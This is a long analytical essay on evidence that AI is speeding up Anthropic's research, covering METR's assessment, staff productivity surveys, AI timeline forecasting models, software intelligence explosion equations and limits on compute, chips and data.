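The published evidence that AI contributed to the acceleration is fairly thin. Researchers described working differently. One told the evaluators that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. 80,000 Hours says the timing also fits, because the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to program unaided for hours. But one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

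So far AI is mostly speeding up human researchers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though staff described "signs of life". Early in 2026, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish. In August it did about a quarter, with people supervising, according to Anthropic's own figures cited by 80,000 Hours.

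The public report omits most of the reasons for the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgment. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

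METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The evaluators also noted that they could lose access to AI companies in future if they criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable.

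### Staff reports and the volume of code

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. Someone who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still wait a week for it to run.

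Earlier reports of this kind deserve the same caution. On the forum LessWrong, wunan discusses an earlier round in which heavy users reported a median speed-up of two times and a mean of more than three. wunan doubts these figures because an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated the actual speed-up in research engineering at only 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later. In May METR criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own researchers still use surveys, which they consider flawed but useful, and ask separately how much faster people work and how much more valuable their output is.

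Records of finished work avoid some of these problems. BestHub's *When AI Accelerates Its Own Development, Where Do New Bottlenecks Appear?* summarises Anthropic's paper *When AI builds itself*. The paper reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the company's code, and a typical engineer was adding about eight times as much code each day as in 2024. Claude's success rate on open-ended engineering tasks had reached 76%. According to the summary, the scarce skills are now setting goals, checking results and keeping control of the work.

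Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that an eightfold increase in code implies a substantial, though not eightfold, increase in progress. His argument depends on how useful extra code is when the rest of the research stays the same. If it is of little use, researchers would write eight times as much only if programming had become at least 23 times as fast, which would free a great deal of time for other work. If extra code is very useful, a smaller gain in programming speed could produce the increase, but each extra piece of code would contribute more. In either case, Kwa calculates that programming agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The result depends on standard economic assumptions and on the extra code being as good as the old.

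Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster researchers must be working if Anthropic's overall progress has doubled. Progress comes from better algorithms and more compute. If each supplied half of the old pace and compute kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total (3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2). Cotra estimates a speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because AI may not be responsible for all of it.

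Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with no extra compute takes nine times the labour, because output rises with the square root of labour. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes 4 to 9. She then raises the estimate to about 10, because a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up that pace takes more labour.

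Cotra finds it striking that this is so close to the 12 times that employees reported. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because her result depends heavily on the doubling. With the same equal split, an overall speed-up of 1.3 times requires algorithms to improve 1.6 times as fast, which takes only 2.6 times the labour. An overall speed-up of 3 times takes 25 times the labour. Both speed-ups are within the range METR would not find surprising, so almost any answer from the Slack polls would have seemed to fit.

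### Other readings of the index

The estimate of 1.9 also depends on assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. Brinsa notes that other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. The confidence interval leaves this out because it covers only uncertainty in each model's score.

Toby Ord objects, as 80,000 Hours reports, that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models. Such a run usually brings a single jump in ability, and if the chart allows for one, the remaining pace is only about 1.4 times the old rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the data in a similar way and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. It is hard to argue that there was only a jump, because the unreleased models' scores kept climbing quickly after Mythos. But these three models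 add less evidence than three new models normally would, because two of them have the same dates as public models, and dprkay takes this to mean that they are versions of the same underlying systems.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the index was never the main reason for METR's conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. According to 80,000 Hours, the unpublished evidence made the evaluators take the doubling more seriously. This is a reasonable answer for readers who trust the evaluators' judgement, but sceptics cannot check that evidence themselves.

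| Calculation | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other assumptions about test difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| A jump with Mythos, then a steeper slope (dprkay) | 1.63 times |
| A jump with Mythos, then a steeper slope (Ord) | 1.4 times |
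| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

The lower figure for all developers fits a rival explanation from the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time, but their improvement sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. Nobody suggested in 2024 that AI agents had caused OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents were not yet good enough.

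A change in the leading company can look like a change in the whole field, as total revenue shows. In spring 2026, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's AI business, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total accelerated largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it.

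80,000 Hours argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started Anthropic's acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. This argument is not conclusive, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted. A better test is whether Anthropic's pace keeps increasing. A late benefit from reinforcement learning should raise the pace once, whereas AI that helps to build better AI could raise it again. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen again recently, which favours AI as the cause, but it has not published enough for readers to judge how strong that evidence is. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the comparison between companies with public data, expecting to undermine METR's result, but said he ended up convinced by it.

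METR lists other ways it could be wrong. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on real work, and many of its benchmarks are close to their maximum scores. The index may also understate progress, because improvement on mathematics tests has not sped up much even though models are now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

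The assessment also covers only one company. If Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, its doubled pace is weak evidence of how fast the best AI is improving. But nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic's models were improving slightly faster than OpenAI's before either company sped up, and still are now that both have. Anthropic has also taken the lead, so under either explanation its pace is now the pace of the best models.

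### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has promised extra security and monitoring once AI dramatically accelerates its progress. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version of the policy, this applies when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause of the speed-up.

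In August Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was still less than twofold. According to Brinsa, a private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

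McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions on the day they came out. He wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much", and promised the company's own analysis in the coming weeks. A few days earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. In a later filing for its stock market listing, reported by 80,000 Hours, it said it had now met the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expected from its next models. The company had not yet decided how to respond and said it was evaluating the implications.

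## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

To turn a pace of progress into a date, a forecaster needs a quantity to track, an estimate of its growth rate, and the level at which the event happens. The simplest version tracks revenue. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gave this method a little weight but noted that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off.

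Other models extend trends in compute or in what AI can do, and the more ambitious ones also account for AI helping to develop better AI. This feedback makes arrival dates much harder to predict, because a small change in its strength can move them by years.

### Two earlier models

In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and when a developer would have that much. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that she took a weighted average of five guesses, some based on the human brain and one on all the computation that animal brains had done during evolution. She then projected effective compute until it reached that average, and got a median of around 2050. Most of her assumptions have held up well, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, relying mainly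 on a study of image recognition, and they improved by about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. A millionfold increase takes six years at the faster rate and 11 at the slower. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on.

Tom Davidson added feedback to this approach in 2023. In his model, AI gradually takes over the tasks involved in improving software and chips, so the next improvement comes sooner. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten, Davidson thought that AI able to do all jobs would probably need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them by economic value. With feedback, he expected AI to close that gap in only about three years. His median date for human-level AI was 2043, but the same model gives about 2030 when it uses the actual growth rates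 from 2020 to 2025. The model has 16 main parameters and about fifty lesser ones, and Alexander suspects that forecasters keep adjusting numbers like these until the answer matches what people around them already believe.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model follows the leading AI company as its software improves. In the model, everything the company's best AI can do depends on its effective compute, which combines the amount of training compute with the efficiency of the algorithms. If training compute doubles and better algorithms make each unit worth three times as much, effective compute rises sixfold.

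The next step is to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The December 2025 estimate extended the trend in METR's time horizons and relied on a guess about how long a task AI must manage before it can replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo guessed three years of human work at an 80% success rate. The estimate also assumed that each doubling of the horizon would come more easily than the last, on the reasoning that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite.

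That assumption has a large effect on the date. With a steady doubling rate and Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, the Automated Coder arrives in 2034 instead of 2029. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), found that this parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049. He doubts that anyone can estimate it well, because the time horizon is too loosely defined.

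The third step is the speed-up from automated coding. As AI takes over some coding tasks, programmers concentrate on the rest, and those remaining tasks limit the overall pace. Extra programmers, human or artificial, also get in each other's way. In the model, a hundredfold increase in the number of programmers has only the same effect as about a tenfold increase in their speed. Faster coding mainly lets the company set up experiments sooner, and the company still needs chips to run them.

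The fourth step is research judgement, or "research taste". The December version assumed that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value out of each experiment as a typical researcher. AI's judgement improves as effective compute grows, and when it matches the best human's, the company has a Superhuman AI Researcher. Better judgement is especially valuable when chips are scarce, because the company learns more from the same number of experiments.

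Finally, the model multiplies research judgement by the amount of experimental work to get total research effort. More effort makes the software more efficient, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. More efficient software means more effective compute, and the loop starts again. The forecasters run the model many times with different parameter values to get a range of dates, then adjust the range by judgement. In December, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of data.

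He had good reason to allow for mistakes. With every parameter at its median, the group's earlier model for *AI 2027* gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, while the new model gave December 2031. (A superhuman coder is a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder.) About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of AI's effect on research before full automation, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Assuming slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, and so did counting compute for experiments as an input. The last year came from new parameter values. Only 0.6 years of the change reflected new evidence about how fast AI was improving.

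### From December 2025 to August 2026

The authors then moved their dates earlier three times in 2026.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder: late 2029 | Automated Coder: mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 | Moved earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder: November 2027; Superhuman AI Researcher: end of 2028 | Automated Coder: January 2030; Superhuman AI Researcher: about 2030 |
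| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 |

The AI Futures Project attributed the April change mostly to METR's data. New models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced the horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, which is over a third of the change in his forecast.

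By August the authors had grown unhappy with time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs. They added a second method based on revenue and a third, their favourite, based on "coding uplift", or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they extrapolate the growth of uplift minus one. Kokotajlo assumed that uplift was 2 in August, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

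The estimate of present uplift is the model's main weakness. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An April survey of Anthropic's staff found an uplift of 4. With the same doubling time, a starting uplift of 1.2 delays the Automated Coder until about May 2029, while 4 brings it forward to September 2027.

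Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him much the same date. But he chose the parameters for all of them, and the authors admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters. The agreement shows that Kokotajlo's beliefs are consistent, which is weaker evidence for the date than agreement between three independent estimates would be.

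The authors also disagreed about how late the Automated Coder might arrive. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives 90th percentiles of April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Brendan Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. In August, Lifland thus saw a 10% chance that AI would still not have replaced programmers by October 2070, even if nobody deliberately slowed it down. That condition was new. Some of the authors had previously been unclear whether their dates allowed for government intervention, so some of the apparent change since December may come from a change in what they were forecasting.

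### The November forecasts

METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts again. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This roughly matches METR's own guesses that the pace had doubled and that without AI it would still have been 1.2 times the earlier pace. Using six methods, they all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and on the same condition give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

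| Method | What it does | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research judgement | Extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per point on the capabilities index | Extends the growing effect that each extra point has on research speed | July or December 2027 |
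| Davidson's toy model | Assumes that software progress runs away | During 2027 |
| Automation at Anthropic | Extends the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extends staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods draw on Anthropic's records or METR's reading of them, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. Only the filtered model is designed to show how automation changes the pace between now and the milestone, and its result is the hardest to interpret. The runs that survive the filter are unusual, since even Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. In a typical surviving run, AI already had the research judgement of an average researcher in September 2026. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the dates later, because the speed-up was then growing more slowly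 than in most of the surviving runs.

If a model gave an observation less than a 4% chance, one of the model's unlikely scenarios may be true, the model may be wrong, or the observation may be wrong. Filtering deals only with the first possibility. Someone who trusted the August model completely would have started with odds of 4 to 96 on a speed-up that large. If METR's evidence is ten times as likely when the speed-up is real as when it isn't, the odds rise to 40 to 96, which is still only a 29% chance. That is too sceptical, because many of the model's parameters were guesses, but the 1.7 is also an estimate based on a subjective judgement. The model's developers looked for what had gone wrong with it and reached no firm conclusion.

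Zvi Mowshowitz gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. These estimates seem to fit the evidence better than a forecast of February 2027.

### Whether software can improve itself on a fixed stock of chips

What happens after AI takes over the research depends on a dispute about chips. New chip factories take years to build, so if progress needs many more chips, automated researchers will soon be waiting for them. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that progress could keep accelerating even if the number of chips stayed the same. Davidson and Houlden turn this into equations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025):

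dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

S is software efficiency, dS/dt is how fast it improves, and a is a constant. Research input, R, combines labour, L, with compute for experiments, C. If λ is below 1, doubling the research input less than doubles the output, because people working in parallel duplicate effort. A higher β means improvements get harder to find more quickly as the software gets better.

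Once AI does all the research, better software provides more research labour from the same chips, so L grows in proportion to S. Replacing L with S, holding C fixed and dividing by S gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λα−β). If λα is greater than β, each improvement brings the next one sooner. The condition for runaway growth is therefore:

r = λα ÷ β > 1

Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and see about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate. They imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally good AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They expect this 900-fold increase in labour to make software progress about eight times as fast, so λα must be around 0.3. They assume that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months, so at eight times that pace the first doubling would take about 11 days.

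With r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. Taken literally, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 11 months. To avoid this, Davidson and Houlden cap software efficiency at somewhere between a million and ten million billion times its starting level. They call that range a massive remaining uncertainty.

With r at 0.8, each doubling takes 5% longer than the last, so progress gradually slows. But software would still double about 19 times in the first year, compared with four times at the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of all AI progress to software, so this would amount to nearly two and a half years of ordinary AI progress in one year. Overall, they estimate a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one, and a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

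Eth and Davidson estimated r from history by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research workforce grew. In image recognition, for example, the best software of 2017 could match earlier results with an eighteenth of the computing power needed in 2012. They think r is probably above 1, meaning that efficiency doubles more often than the number of researchers. But companies were also buying many more chips in those years, and some of the improvement must have come from the extra experiments those chips allowed. Davidson and Houlden adjust for this, though they admit that guesswork strongly affects their results.

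Sceptics have a stronger objection to the formula for R, which lets labour make up for any shortage of chips. With C fixed, enough researchers can still raise R as high as they like. Economists often use a more flexible formula, shown here with equal weights on labour and compute:

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is close to zero, this behaves like the earlier formula. When ρ is negative, neither labour nor compute can fully replace the other, so a fixed stock of chips limits R however many researchers there are. At −0.5, the value Davidson took from similar cases in economics for his 2023 model, unlimited labour can multiply research input by at most four. At −0.15, the AI Futures Project's median, the limit is a factor of about 100. The dispute about runaway progress could depend entirely on which value is closer to the truth, but nobody has observed research with hundreds of times more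 labour than usual per chip.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) treat experimental compute as the input that drives algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out runaway progress on a fixed number of chips.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* gave this some support, as they thought a tenfold cut in compute would make them only 40% slower. But 900 times as much labour on the same chips would leave each researcher with a nine-hundredth of the compute, which is far outside the interviewees' experience.

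The AI Futures Project argues instead that better research judgement gets more out of each experiment, which would help even if AI companies never found a way to make experiments cheaper. But in the model's median case in December, better judgement alone did not lead to runaway progress, and each doubling of AI's effect on research took 20% longer than the last. The doublings got faster in 38% of runs. In August the project also began to simulate the training run that a company needs before it can benefit from better software, and this change made very fast progress less likely in the model.

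METR's finding does little to settle this. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, so extra labour must currently help. But a 1.7-fold speed-up is well below a limit of either fourfold or 100-fold. The November evidence is much more useful for judging when AI could take over research than how far it could go on the chips available.

Early automation of AI research does not require runaway growth. Kwa's model has eight parameters, to the AI Futures Model's 33, and leaves out full automation, superhuman judgement and faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons. If AI automates a share f of research, the work left to people limits the speed-up to 1 ÷ (1 − f), so automating half the tasks at most doubles the pace and automating 99% multiplies it by at most 100. The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032. METR is not very confident in the exact year, but Kwa thinks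 any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. Kwa assumes that human research labour doubles every year and compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, so a shortage of money or electricity before then would delay his date.

### If AI contributes less than METR guessed

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) describes METR's 80% as tentative. If Anthropic's pace has doubled but AI accounts for only half of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.5 times the old pace, and AI would multiply that by 2 ÷ 1.5, or 1.33. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a multiplier of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. The two estimates are close, which would give forecasters little reason to abandon their August dates.

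A rough calculation can extrapolate the speed-up from AI, minus one, in the same way as coding uplift, using one estimate for May 2026 and another for November. *AI 2027* estimates that a superhuman coder would speed up AI progress fivefold, which can serve as the endpoint.

| Assumption | Speed-up in May 2026 | Speed-up in November 2026 | Fivefold speed-up reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's guesses | 1.2 | 1.7 | July 2027 |
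| AI causes half of a doubled pace; smaller effect in May too | 1.1 | 1.33 | November 2027 |
| AI causes half of a doubled pace; May estimate unchanged | 1.2 | 1.33 | April 2029 |
| Pace up only 1.4 times (the figure for all developers), half of it due to AI | 1.1 | 1.17 | December 2029 |

Each of these dates rests on two uncertain points, and a fivefold speed-up is an easier target than a Superhuman AI Researcher, but the rows are still worth comparing. Assuming a smaller present effect from AI delays the date by only four months if that effect is still growing just as fast, but by almost two years if it is also growing more slowly. METR's guess of 80% therefore matters less than whether the share was much smaller six months earlier, and there is even less evidence about that.

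One of the November methods, the straight-line forecast of research judgement, hardly depends on AI's share. It gives September 2027 at the latest, assuming no further acceleration. That is ten months from November 2026 at double the old pace. It would take 14 months at 1.4 times the old pace, and 20 months, until July 2028, if progress fell back to the old pace. The method gives early dates because it rates AI's present judgement as so close to that of the best researchers.

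The evidence on AI's research judgement is mixed. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which found that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans' research judgement on tasks with checkable answers. Greenblatt found AI's research taste poor in April, though he was testing an earlier generation of models. If AI does well only where it can check its answers, the straight-line forecast starts from too high a level, and even a permanently doubled pace of progress might not produce a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

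These cases should be easier to tell apart by May 2027. If METR's guesses are right and growth continues, AI will by then be speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 3.5. On the slower path to April 2029, the factor will be around 1.6.

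## Whether compute, data and money can keep growing past 2030

Kwa's forecast of 99% automation of AI research in 2032 assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Several writers doubt that compute can keep growing that fast for long afterward. They expect progress to slow around 2030 if transformative AI has not arrived by then, even if current methods still work.

In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he updated in October 2026, Benjamin Todd argues that AI has improved quickly because companies have multiplied both compute and research staff year after year. He expects shortages of both around the end of the decade. Wiblin makes the same argument about chips and memory. Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of training-run sizes on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody will build a trillion-dollar training system unless there is AGI or a ten-trillion-dollar AI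 company by about 2029. Without such a system, he argues, compute will grow only as fast as chips improve.

### Chips, power and data

Todd estimates that the compute available for AI is growing about threefold a year. Wiblin cites a similar estimate from Epoch AI, a doubling every seven months. Part of this growth has come from diverting chip production from other products. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all the leading AI chips, and until recently most of its advanced capacity went to mobile phones. AI chips now take up around half of that capacity.

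AI's share of TSMC's capacity can double only once more. For compute to keep growing threefold a year, the number of chips has to roughly double each year, because better chips supply a factor of 1.3 to 1.6. If TSMC's capacity grows by 20% a year, AI will need all of it within a year or two. Further growth will then depend on new factories, which need lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon. ASML is the sole maker of the advanced machines, and Todd thinks that even at full capacity it might allow world chip output to grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year, and progress that used to take two years would take three to five.

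Chips are already scarce. Over the past decade the price of a given amount of compute fell by about 30% a year, but Wiblin reports that the cost of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026. High prices give manufacturers a reason to expand, and TSMC has invested only $150 billion over the last five years, little compared with the trillions that AI might eventually earn. But investment takes a long time to produce more chips. Even during this boom, the number of lithography machines in operation is growing by only 20% a year.

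Electricity is probably a looser limit. At current sales, AI chips will use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would use 40%. The US could build enough power stations to supply them, though regulation or a shortage of skilled workers might cause delays. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford to pay two or three times the usual price. If chip production reaches its limit first, demand for power will not grow tenfold in two years.

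Training data looked like a more urgent problem before reinforcement learning became widely used. A company can now set a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them. Pretraining does not seem to have run out of data either. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites a METR estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Progress in the models' abilities did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why. Data could still limit progress on tasks that AI can learn only from years of real-world results.

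Skilled people are scarce too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no company can keep up that rate for long. 80,000 Hours expects the growth of the research workforce to slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can replace researchers by then. If the growth of compute and staff both slow dramatically, progress that now takes two years might take five to seven.

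### Time horizons and the growth of compute

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker turned this kind of argument into a forecast in November 2025, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model starts from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply the effect of that compute, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation gives how fast algorithms improve. It has the same form as Davidson and Houlden's equation for software, but its only input is E, the compute a company uses for experiments. The model leaves out research labour, human or artificial.

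Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate is steady only when E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

While compute is growing as fast as it is now, algorithms approach this rate within months.

Now let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon then grows at γ times the combined growth rate of C and A. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of a company's research compute, both grow at the same rate, g:

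growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly steady rates, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their algorithms and differ mainly in compute, so γ should be the slope of a straight line on a logarithmic chart of horizon against compute. A single slope for both families accounted for 91% of the variation. The line flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which is an inefficient way to use extra compute. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute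 makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. This evidence is limited, because it covers only two families and the researchers inferred Qwen's horizons from other benchmarks.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, which the press had reported in September 2025. Under those projections, OpenAI's compute would grow at about its usual rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The forecast date for month-long tasks at 50% success moved from 2029 on the simple trend to 2033, and the date for 80% success moved back seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the necessary doublings happen after compute growth slows. They would be longer still if γ declines as compute grows, as the flattened line may indicate. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the horizon by 45% instead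 of 50%.

Two of the inputs are out of date. The simple trend assumed that horizons double every seven months, but they have doubled about every four months since 2024. OpenAI's projections predate the 2026 jump in AI revenue. The faster doubling is also a problem for the model's rule, which would require compute to grow 1.75 times as fast to match it. 80,000 Hours attributes the faster doubling to reinforcement learning instead, but reinforcement learning already uses most of the training compute, so it probably can't keep providing the extra speed.

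The rule can still give a rough idea of how much a slowdown would matter. Suppose compute triples every year until the end of 2028 and then grows 1.5-fold a year, as Todd fears. Horizons would then grow at 37% of their earlier rate (ln 1.5 ÷ ln 3). The table starts from the 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026.

| Tasks at 80% success | Doubling every 4 months | The same, with compute slowing in 2029 | Doubling every 7 months | The same, with compute slowing in 2029 |
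|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long | April 2028 | April 2028 | September 2029 | December 2030 |
| Year-long | June 2029 | April 2030 | October 2031 | August 2036 |

In April, Kokotajlo required an Automated Coder to handle year-long tasks with 80% success. On the faster trend, AI manages month-long tasks before chips run short, and the compute slowdown delays year-long tasks by only ten months. On the slower trend, it delays them by nearly five years. A slowdown therefore matters most to people who already doubt that the recent pace will last.

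### Better algorithms

The best reply to all this is that recent progress has relied less on large training runs than outsiders thought. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI's abilities in recent years. He also discloses that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that led the field, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 in 2023, by 80,000 Hours' figures, so most of these Claude models used less than five times as much compute. Growth of fourfold a year would have multiplied compute by 64 over those three years.

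METR likewise ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish expects that progress may keep speeding up without much larger training runs as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

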